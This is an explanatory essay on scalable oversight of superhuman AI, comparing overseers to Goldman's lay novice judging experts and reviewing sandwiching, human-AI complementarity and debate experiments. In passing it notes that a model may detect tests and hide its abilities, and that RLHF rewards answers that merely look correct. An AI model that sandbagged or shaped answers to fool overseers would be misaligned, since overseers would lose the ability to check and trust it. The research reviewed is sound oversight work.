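# The lay user's predicament as a model of human oversight of superhuman AI

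## Judging an expert whose work one cannot check

A lay user is someone who relies on an AI system's answer in a field where they cannot check it, as people often do when they ask about medicine, law or money. Overseers, the people and organisations that train AI systems, approve them for release and correct their mistakes, face the same difficulty wherever a system knows more than they do. Researchers often use the lay user's situation to study the overseer's. They give a question to a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, let a better-informed adviser argue for an answer, and count how often the judge ends up believing something false.

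In a 2019 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of the research organisation Ought, described a typical case in which someone who wears glasses wonders whether to have laser eye surgery instead. One adviser answers that the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another answers that over ten years the operation will save more money and time than it requires. Both answers sound sensible, and the person cannot tell which is better. If they ask for more detail, the advisers mostly make further claims, about complication rates or the healing of the cornea, that only an eye specialist could assess.

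### Goldman's novice

Philosophers discussed this problem long before chatbots existed. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces it back to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a man who pretends to be one. John Hardwig (1985) argued that a layperson who relies on an expert does so blindly. Goldman thinks this goes too far, because a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons of their own for thinking that the expert's reasons are good.

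Goldman considers a deliberately hard case in which two people who claim expertise contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field, or too little confidence in them to use them, and lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before the decision is due. A scientist assessing a colleague is better off, because the scientist can start from their own views of the subject. The novice is more like a juror who did not see the crime and hears two witnesses disagree. The juror can at least find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether a novice can run comparable checks on someone who claims to know things and not merely to have seen them.

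An expert's argument contains exoteric statements, which a novice can verify, such as the price of an operation, and esoteric statements, which belong to the field itself and which the novice cannot verify. Sometimes the vocabulary is the obstacle, but more often the novice understands an esoteric statement and still cannot tell whether it is true. A chatbot that explains every technical term in plain language therefore helps the novice understand its advice without helping them verify it.

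What Goldman calls direct justification requires seeing that an argument's premises are true and that they support its conclusion. A novice can rarely do this because so many of the premises are esoteric, and must usually rely on indirect justification instead, watching how the experts argue and inferring which of them knows more. Suppose one expert rebuts every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never manages to answer back. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but the pattern is some evidence that the first expert has greater expertise, which makes that expert's conclusion more likely to be true.

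This inference is delicate, as Goldman admits. Quick, smooth replies might also suggest mastery, but a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without it. The cue is even weaker with language models, because they tend to write fluently whether they are right or wrong. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on when people should trust AI as a source, notes that models are often overconfident, which can make it harder for users to assess what they hear.

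Goldman considers five sources of evidence: the rival experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Counting heads looks like the obvious way out, and Goldman spends some effort on showing when it fails. Write H for the disputed claim, X for the event that one expert believes it and Y for the event that a second expert does too. On learning of both beliefs, the novice should multiply the odds on H by

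P(X | H) × P(Y | X and H) ÷ [P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and not H)].

Suppose each expert has a 0.8 probability of believing H if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. A novice who starts at even odds should move to 4 to 1 on learning that one expert believes H, and to 16 to 1 if a second expert reached the same view independently. But if the second blindly follows the first, they would agree whether H is true or false, so the odds stay at 4 to 1, however many such followers there are. Someone who echoes the first expert only 40% of the time also adds nothing if they are just as likely to echo a falsehood as a truth. The novice needs a reason to think that the second expert would have caught at least some of the first one's errors, for example because they ran their own experiment or looked for objections the first had missed.

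Third-party appraisal includes ratings, degrees and professional licences. Goldman treats these as an indirect form of agreement among experts, because an authority certifies trainees when they have mastered the methods and accepted the facts it considers fundamental. Credentials therefore have the same weakness as counting how many experts agree. If a whole discipline shares a bias, its credentials will reflect that bias.

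An expert's interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Even a reader who knows nothing about oncology can consider who sponsored a study when deciding how far to trust it. This information is less helpful when two disagreeing experts both have something to gain, or when an entire field exaggerates its findings to attract funding.

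Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can check a track record even in a field whose answers they cannot at first assess, because a statement is esoteric, or beyond a person's ability to check, only relative to that person's position, and positions change. Few people in 2001 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will be able to. A novice who repeatedly sees an astronomer's predictions come true can infer that the astronomer has some special way of knowing, without learning what it is. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work. Luck is a poor explanation in such cases, since a doctor who picks a drug that cures has picked it from thousands. Once novices have verified a few experts in this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

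Goldman calls the overall result mixed, a cause for "neither elation nor gloom". Track records show that a novice can sometimes identify an expert, which answers the sceptic who denies that this is ever possible. They are less useful to someone who must choose between two opinions on eye surgery this week, or to a juror, who cannot look up how often an expert witness has been right.

### Why an overseer is in the same position

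Developers train most chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns from many such choices to predict which answers raters will approve. The developers then adjust the chat model so that its answers earn higher predicted approval. This procedure pushes the model towards correct answers only where raters can recognise them, and otherwise towards answers that look correct to someone who does not know the subject.

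Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for both this problem and the methods proposed to address it. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. This shifted the focus from supervisors' lack of time to their lack of knowledge, which would remain a problem even with unlimited time. Both problems appear in current work on AI agents, the systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists agents that act faster than a person can review and agents that work outside the reviewer's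 expertise. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows the supervisor to be any weak evaluator, human or not, which is why a small model can stand in for a person in some experiments.

The later definition puts the overseer in the novice's position. An overseer who must reward one of two answers from a stronger model faces two claims to expertise and many esoteric statements. The overseer cannot use their own opinion to decide, because the model was built to know more than they do. Unlike the lay user, however, the overseer has power over the expert, including the power to decide what the expert gains by being believed.

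Stuhlmüller built his talk around that power. He supposed that many experts, some of them people and some machine-learning systems, could answer the question about laser surgery, and that each cared only about the score the asker gave the answer, not about the asker. The score would be payment for a person and the reward signal in training for a machine. He asked whether the asker could set up the interaction so that these experts ended up as helpful as one who did care. The summary that Ought (2019) published with the talk gives two sample questions side by side: whether to have a medical procedure, which a patient would ask, and what the risks are in deploying a particular AI system, which an overseer would ask. Stuhlmüller treats both as instances of one task.

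Stuhlmüller acknowledged that human and machine experts differ, but set the differences aside. Human experts vary in what they know and want things besides money, while machine experts raise questions about training data and how training can go wrong. In his account, both pose a problem of incentive design that already exists outside AI. For example, a funder pays a university to find the best treatment for cancer, but the researchers also want to look impressive and collect citations. Stuhlmüller did not think experts could ultimately be treated as pure score-maximisers, but he started from that assumption because a method that works with indifferent experts requires very little trust.

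He also distinguished tasks with an outcome anyone can judge, such as winning a game of Go or persuading someone to buy a book, from open-ended tasks, such as finding a book that will actually help that person. In open-ended tasks, much of the work is figuring out what success would be. The results may take ten years to arrive and still be hard to interpret, so the asker cannot rely on them to judge the expert. Nor can the asker check the reasoning, since people delegate to experts for knowledge they lack themselves. In Goldman's terms, the track record comes too late and direct justification is unavailable. Ought intended its work with human participants as preparation for using machines, and its *What we do and why* (2019) announced a plan to automate the participants' role gradually.

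Two years later the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed practising on existing AI models, with health advice as the leading example. GPT-3, a text-generating model that OpenAI had released in 2020, had learned a great deal about symptoms and remedies, perhaps enough to advise a sick person better than strangers on an internet forum would. But by default it tended to write like those strangers. Cotra asked how people who know less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had. She saw this as a small version of the long-run problem of supervising models that are better than almost everyone at almost everything.

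Bowman and colleagues use the same example to explain why a model can give poor answers even when it has learned the relevant information. The text such a model learns from includes more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also outdated and debunked research and a good deal of uninformed social media. They call a model capable of a task if modest further training or a few good examples would make it perform well. A capable model is misaligned on that task if it performs badly when someone simply asks. A lay user who gets a poor answer from a misaligned model is therefore getting a worse answer than the model could be made to give.

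### Goldman's list as a list of oversight methods

Each of Goldman's five sources of evidence roughly corresponds to something overseers do or propose to do. These parallels are an interpretation that goes beyond Goldman, who was writing about human experts.

| Evidence open to a novice | Nearest oversight method | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| The rivals' arguments | Debate between two models; critiques of one model's answer by another | The judge may reward skill in arguing |
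| Agreement of other experts | Comparing several models, or several answers from one | Models with similar training may share errors |
| Appraisal by third parties | Independent outside evaluators | Somebody has to be able to judge the evaluators |
| Interests and biases | Control over what training rewards | Rewarding approval creates a motive to please |
| Track record | Test questions with known answers | Success may not carry over to questions nobody can mark |

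Debate is the closest match. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one, weighing their explanations without attempting the underlying task. The full version, as Bowman and colleagues describe it, trains the two sides to beat each other, which pushes the side with the wrong answer to make the best case it can. This helps the judge for the same reason it would help Goldman's novice, who learns something from an expert's rebuttals only if the other side has really tried.

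Goldman's blind-follower calculation matters most when a user treats agreement as evidence. Bowman and colleagues suggest that non-clinicians might put a medical question to a model in many different ways and accept only answers that are consistent and supported by reasonable-sounding evidence, though they add that this is not guaranteed to work. Goldman's calculation partly explains why. Ten answers from one model don't count as the opinions of ten experts, because a model that picked up a debunked treatment from its training text may well recommend it however the user phrases the question. Agreement between different models is better evidence than agreement between repeated samples from one model, but only to the extent that one model would have avoided the other's mistake.

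Outside appraisal can come from people or from machines. Marchal and colleagues suggest that when two trustworthy AI agents give conflicting information, a third could adjudicate and keep a log of its reasoning for audit. This helps if the third agent is better at the job or easier to check; otherwise the novice has a third expert to judge. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, and that their staff may struggle to verify this oversight. They want secure access for independent third parties. Marchal and colleagues also point out that much of a human expert's credibility comes from institutions such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty, which have few equivalents for AI sources so far.

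An overseer has an advantage in dealing with an expert's interests that no patient or juror has. Goldman's novice can only discover a bias and discount for it, whereas an overseer decides what the AI is rewarded for. But RLHF rewards approval, and an overseer who cannot recognise the truth cannot reward it directly.

Test questions with known answers give the overseer a track record on demand, whereas a layperson judging Goldman's astronomer has to wait for the predicted eclipse. Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to pass tests of competence in each field, under expert supervision, before wide deployment. They concede that where a system comes to know more than people do, evaluators will have to look at how it reasons as well as whether its answers are accurate. This brings back the difficulty of checking reasoning one does not fully understand. Unlike the astronomer, a model may also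 detect that it is being tested and hide what it can do, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a major practical challenge. If a model recognises the tests, its record shows only how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

Some methods have no obvious place in the table. Recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification split an evaluation that is too hard for a person into smaller ones that a person, or an assistant trained by people, can manage. Process supervision rewards single steps of reasoning instead of final answers. Goldman's novice waits for esoteric statements to become exoteric with time, whereas these methods try to make them exoteric by breaking them into parts. The methods work best where each step has a definite right answer, as in mathematics. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* judges it too early to rank them against debate for AI agents in commercial use. Researchers designed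 such scalable oversight protocols to make oversight by AI systems trustworthy. AI systems already do oversight work inside companies, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, nobody has documented a leading AI company using these protocols in production.

### Sandwiching

To test any of these methods, researchers need to know when the overseer has been fooled, but an overseer who could tell would not need the method. To address this, Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, which uses a model whose ability at a task lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts understand the task and mean well but lack some crucial knowledge or skill, while the experts have everything they need to judge the work. In the health example, these are people without medical training and clinicians. Cotra also suggested having non-programmers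 supervise a model that writes code, and people who barely know French supervise one that translates.

Bowman and colleagues describe the procedure as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get good performance out of the model using the method under study, revising their attempts until they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts join only at that point, to review what the model does and compare it with a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers improve the oversight method and repeat the process until they can say whether methods of that type are good enough and, if not, how often they fail and how much harm the failures would do.

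The ban on expert help before the end covers written material too, so the non-clinicians may not consult the medical literature. If they could, a good result might be due to a textbook, and the overseer of a system that has surpassed the experts will have no textbook to consult. The delay also tests whether the non-experts' confidence is justified, because they stop when they feel sure and only then do the experts score their answers. A method that leaves people sure but wrong is more dangerous than one that leaves them in doubt, and without the late scoring the two could be hard to tell apart. The experts also catch mistakes within the experiment, before anyone acts on bad medical advice. The goal is a method reliable enough to succeed on the first attempt without experts to check the result.

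In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts work on questions whose answers they cannot check, and experts then score the result. The scoring lets anyone see whether the answer was right, much as an eclipse lets a layperson check an astronomer's prediction. The design depends on the same system being an authority for one person and not for another. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophical paper on when people should defer to machines, defines being an authority for someone as being in a substantially better position than that person to reach their goals in a given field. A model can be an authority for a patient but not for the patient's doctor. Sandwiching therefore needs experts who are still ahead of the model, or at least an answer key that such experts have written, and in some fields these experts are getting harder to find. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems have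 already outperformed specialists with doctorates on some benchmarks of biological and chemical knowledge that could serve misuse.

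## Non-experts questioning an unreliable chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022. They gave non-experts a chat assistant that was often wrong and tested whether conversation alone would help them answer more questions correctly than they or the assistant could separately. They chose conversation because it was the obvious place to start, not because they expected it to be the best way to supervise an AI. They also simplified Cotra's design by not letting participants retrain the assistant and by using an existing answer key in place of experts.

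Half of the participants worked on MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions, from high-school to professional level. In a typical question, a farmer sells land on condition that buyers divide it only into large plots for family houses, and the participant has to pick the legal name for such a condition. The assistant's advantage here was its knowledge. The other half worked on QuALITY, a set of questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words. Each text takes 15 to 30 minutes to read and participants had five minutes, so the assistant's advantage was having the whole text when they had time for only a small part of it.

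The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Participants could ask it anything. They had a reset button that wiped its memory of the conversation, because the assistant tended not to contradict itself and often built on earlier mistakes.

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people, five for MMLU and five for QuALITY. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it. The results exclude the person who scored 84% alone on MMLU and the one who scored 89% alone on QuALITY. Both beat the assistant's best score, so they were not non-experts in the sense sandwiching requires. Excluding them is defensible, but it removes the people the assistant was least likely to help and leaves only four for each set.

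| Share of questions right | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the assistant, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Skilled humans, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

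On both MMLU and QuALITY, people using the assistant scored about ten points higher than the assistant's best score and much higher than they did unaided. Participants credited the way they asked questions. On MMLU, they learned to trust the assistant on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions first, so that a wrong answer would not influence their thinking, and then asked whether each option was true or false, resetting the assistant between questions. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation and searched the story for it. In Goldman's terms, a quotation makes an esoteric claim exoteric. Participants had no comparable text to search on MMLU.

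One MMLU example shows how cross-examination can fail. The question was which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and his colleagues. In separate conversations, the participant asked whether the answer was laissez-faire and whether it was authoritarian. The assistant rejected both and spoke well of leaders who involve their followers, so the participant chose "democratic" instead of the correct answer, "authoritarian". The assistant had contradicted itself, ranking laissez-faire leadership as the least productive in one conversation and authoritarian leadership as the least productive in the other. The participant either missed this or thought it unimportant, since both replies seemed to favour the same option.

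The assistant also made people more confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. When the four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. An overseer who accepted only those answers would still have been wrong about one time in five on MMLU.

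Participants saw the right answer after each question, which no overseer of a superhuman system would, so they could see which ways of asking worked. This feedback probably did little for their scores, which barely changed between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But it spared them the hardest part of the task, deciding without feedback when a method is reliable enough to use.

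### Answer if I know, otherwise defer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used transcripts shared by Bowman and colleagues to check whether the questioning had really produced the gains. On MMLU, longer conversations tended to end in worse answers, the opposite of what might be expected if it had. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and those who pressed the reset button at least once were less likely to be right than those who never did. The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), adds that accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. When Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model, participants sent an average of 3.6 messages before a right answer and 5.8 before a wrong one.

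Hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so these figures do not show that asking the assistant questions did harm. But the figures fit a much simpler account of how the participants succeeded, which Recchia and colleagues put as a rule: answer the question yourself if you know the answer, and otherwise defer to the model.

Suppose that a judge knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. Alone, the judge gets the 30% right plus a quarter of the other 70%, which makes 47.5%. Now give the judge a model that is right 60% of the time, on familiar and unfamiliar questions alike. Under the rule the pair scores

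0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.72.

At 72%, the pair is 24.5 points ahead of the judge and 12 points ahead of the model, although the judge has not evaluated anything the model said. Next, replace the model with one that is right 95% of the time, and suppose more realistically that the judge is right on only 90% of the questions they think they know. The pair now scores

0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.935.

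This is 93.5%, below the model's own 95%. The judge would do better to ignore what they know and accept every answer.

In general, if the judge feels sure about a share k of the questions and is right on a fraction a of those, while the model is right on a fraction m of every kind of question, the pair's lead over the model is k × (a − m). This lead comes entirely from what the judge already knew. It shrinks as the model improves and becomes negative once m exceeds a. The formula does not measure the judge's ability to spot a bad argument, which is the ability an overseer needs. So a pair that outperforms both the judge and the model alone does not show that the judge can oversee the model.

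A rough calculation that neither team makes suggests that the rule is enough to explain the MMLU result. People who score 57.2% on four-option questions, and who either know an answer or guess blindly, must know about 43% of the answers. If they defer on the remaining 57% to an assistant that is right 57.2% of the time, they will score 75.6%, and the participants scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since real people have partial knowledge and the assistant was probably weaker on the questions that people found hard. Good questioning may have made up for some of that weakness, but the participants could have reached their score without it.

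On QuALITY, participants could hardly have known the answers to questions about a story they had not read, so the rule would have been of little use. Recchia and colleagues also found no link there between the length of a conversation and its success. The ability to check quotations more likely explains the participants' results. This makes QuALITY the better evidence that people can supervise an unreliable assistant, though only when the source is in front of them and they have the expertise to understand it but not the time to read it.

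### When the judge starts with almost no knowledge

Recchia and colleagues wanted to find out what questioning achieves on its own, so they needed questions on which prior knowledge would hardly help. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers had tested it on every question beforehand and arranged the sets so that its direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

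Participants knew that the assistant was right most of the time but not always. They had also read a tutorial on the techniques that Bowman's participants had recommended. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, talked to the assistant, and then estimated the probabilities again. They typically spent about seven minutes per question and could not consult any other source. Half of them also read two arguments by the model before the conversation, one for each answer, which amounts to a single-round debate.

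The participants' accuracy rose from about 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time, and the difference between 71% and 75% is statistically significant. People who had read the paired arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for people who had not, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

The overall score combines questions the model had originally got wrong with questions it had got right. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. When Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations, they found that in 20 the assistant had given the right answer this time. In another 12, the participant had made a lucky slip, already known the answer, broken the rules by looking it up, or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the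 192, participants drew contradictions out of the assistant or pieced together the right answer from what it told them. The overall score also implies that participants went wrong on roughly 100 of the 576 questions the model had originally answered correctly, which is more than they gained by correcting its mistakes.

Reading arguments for both sides did make people clearly more accurate on questions where the model's direct answer was wrong, and less inclined to move towards the model's answer in general. There was no matching loss on the questions the model had got right. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so the benefit was too small to show in the overall result. An overseer might still value it highly, because a supervisor adds something only by catching the model's errors. However, Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs a fresh test.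 People who had read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, probably because those who had heard only from the assistant trusted it more, and it was usually right.

Even the successful conversations are not entirely reassuring, because many of them depended on the judge catching the assistant in a contradiction. That method would fail with a model whose wrong answers are consistent, whether or not the consistency is deliberate.

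### Searching for evidence after seeing the answer

In their larger experiment, Recchia and colleagues let participants use a search engine as well as question the chatbot. They recruited more committed participants, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions again covered Lojban and the same two areas of law, and the medical questions were about surgery. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and the two options differed by a single word.

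The freelancers first gave their own probability for each answer. They then read an answer with reasons from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and gave a new probability. Finally, they searched the web for about 20 minutes without AI and gave a last probability. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For the Lojban sentence, these included what exactly the two differing words meant.

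The research questions did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, and people without them 74%. Neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 without doing any research. Specialists who reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

On average, the web searches also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Confidence rose less in those cases than when GPT-4 was right, so searching did help participants somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes, and the participants' notes support this explanation. One person who had become surer of a wrong answer wrote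 that nothing they found had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another checked each suggested point, found that it agreed with GPT-4, and concluded that GPT-4 was right.

This reasoning fails for the same reason as counting Goldman's blind followers. A wrong answer to a legal question usually contains many true statements about the law. Confirming them feels like progress but doesn't help a layperson choose between answers, because they would be true whichever answer was correct. The layperson needs a fact that fits one answer and not the other, and may not know what such a fact would look like.

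Another possible explanation is that the questions that misled GPT-4 were misleading in themselves, so that a layperson who had never seen its answer would have tended to make the same mistake. Ruling this out would take a large group who researched the questions without an AI answer. Recchia and colleagues had only ten such people, who averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. These results raise the possibility that seeing the answer first holds good researchers back, but the group is too small to show it. The bias also persisted among the last 39 participants, whose confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers rose after research even though they earned an extra $15 for almost every right answer.

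This design is closer to ordinary life than most studies of consultancy, in which the adviser argues for a randomly chosen side. Here the model argued for its own answer, so deference was a sensible policy and therefore hard to improve on. An overseer who already knows a generally reliable system's answer starts with a good reason to agree, and has to find the cases where the system is wrong.

### Later studies with stronger models

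The OpenAI models in both of Recchia's experiments date from 2023, and Bowman's assistant is older still. The closest later counterpart on MMLU is *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), in which several hundred people answered questions alone or with one of two models, either GPT-4o, which was strong at the time, or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The results follow the pattern the deference rule predicts. On physics questions, people alone scored 55%, GPT-4o alone scored 97%, and people using GPT-4o scored 84%. Llama alone scored 62%, and people using it scored between 67% and 73%, depending on whether they had first tried the question alone. People using Llama could match or slightly beat its score, but people using GPT-4o fell well short of its score in physics and mathematics.

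Users often went wrong because the assistant had not given them the right answer, rather than because they judged its answer badly. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right when it received the full text but that users with GPT-4o got wrong. It had given the user the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. In the rest it had given a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had left out something important or asked a slightly different question. The study had disabled copying and pasting of the question to imitate someone with a problem in their head. An overseer who has the task in writing can avoid most of these failures, but a lay user often cannot, because they lack the expertise to know which details matter.

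*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) studies complementarity, where a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. It compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The people's majority answer was right on 50% of the questions in the main comparison, and the model was right on 69%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so choosing perfectly between the two could have raised accuracy by at most 8.9 points over the model alone. The researchers tested an automated rule similar to the deference rule, which used the human answer when the person was confident and the model was not. It added 0.4 points, because the model's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

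Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy on these questions rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's. They mostly became better at accepting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17 points when the model's suggestions were right and by a statistically insignificant 5 points when the suggestions were wrong.

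A larger study from October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found that help of this kind can make people worse at catching errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks that resemble real oversight, such as detecting deception or deciding whether an AI agent's plan is safe. They deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make many mistakes. Without help, panels of three people were right on 36.7% of the questions that the models got wrong, but this fell to 20.6% when people saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, in random order and with reasons. When Google's Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in most of them, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, even though the panels' overall accuracy rose by two points.

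Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove that the assistance caused the decline. But accuracy was also lower on a task where a missed error could be dangerous. Unaided panels judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans correctly, compared with 81.2% for panels that saw Sonnet's candidate answers and 84.9% for panels that worked through Gemini's subtasks. On the safe plans, accuracy was higher with both kinds of help.

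## Debates about a text the judge has not read

Debate gives an overseer a second model with an incentive to find the first one's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check without help.

Two players see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge, who may know far less than either player, decides which one said the most true and useful things. That player wins and the other loses. In training, a model would play against a copy of itself, much as programs learn Go.

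Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters, Alice and Bob, answering someone who asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the asker's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement has to answer the one before, so Alice would lose if she now switched to Hawaii. The debate therefore follows one line through an enormous tree of possible arguments. The judge never sees the rest of the tree, but has evidence about it if a strong opponent who could have attacked anywhere found no better argument.

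Debate depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, because a liar faces an opponent who knows just as much and benefits from exposing the lie. In the original proposal, the players choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to lie. Most experiments instead assign one player the right answer and the other a wrong one, so that researchers can count how often the judge picks the wrong answer.

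### The complexity result

The theoretical case for debate comes from an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. A polynomial-time judge's working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. With one written proof to check, the judge can confirm answers to the questions in NP. If two players debate for a polynomial number of turns and both play optimally, the judge can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, given unlimited time.

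For example, the debate might be about how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. Alice states the total and the totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the overall total is false, at least one of the totals for the halves must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks the false part, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. For numbers of up to 100 digits, this takes about 330 steps. Nobody could check the original total by counting, but the judge only has to add, subtract and test whether one number is prime.

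The theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistakes on the final step. It also allows a different judge designed for each problem, whereas an overseer has to work with the people available. Irving and colleagues therefore call the result an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether people judge well enough. People may favour what they already believe, and a dishonest player may build an argument so long that neither side can locate the flaw. Later theory has reduced the judge's work, though the judge must still get the remaining checks right. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the number of places in the transcript that a judge must inspect need grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the problem adds a roughly fixed number of checks.

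### Hiding the evidence

To test debate as a way of supervising superhuman systems, researchers need debaters who are more capable than the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested creating an information gap, in which the debaters see information that the judge cannot, so that greater knowledge stands in for better thinking.

Irving and colleagues first tested debate without human participants. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. With six pixels picked at random, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest player picked the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could pick the most promising of the nine wrong digits. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. The researchers thought this restriction essential,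 since two players cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if neither can show the coin.

Later experiments replaced the digit with stories from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension set that Bowman's participants had worked on. Researchers usually kept two answers per question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for assigned answers in at most 500 characters, with up to three quotations. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to use this material and the story itself. On about half of the questions, those whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, judges scored 68% with the story alone, 73% when they also had both sides' quotations, and 72% when the arguments were added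 as well.

Because the two arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also kept only the 16 best judges from a trial of 32, gave them up to five minutes for each judgement and let them decline to answer. Judges who had the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. Those who also had the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

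### Consultancy as the comparison

Neither of these experiments included a judge who heard from only one expert. Without that comparison, a good result for debate might only mean that hearing from any expert helps. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison, called consultancy. A single consultant who has read the story argues for one answer, chosen at random so that it is right half the time, and the judge asks questions. The consultant may write and quote twice as much per turn as each debater, so that judges can receive the same amount of material per round either way.

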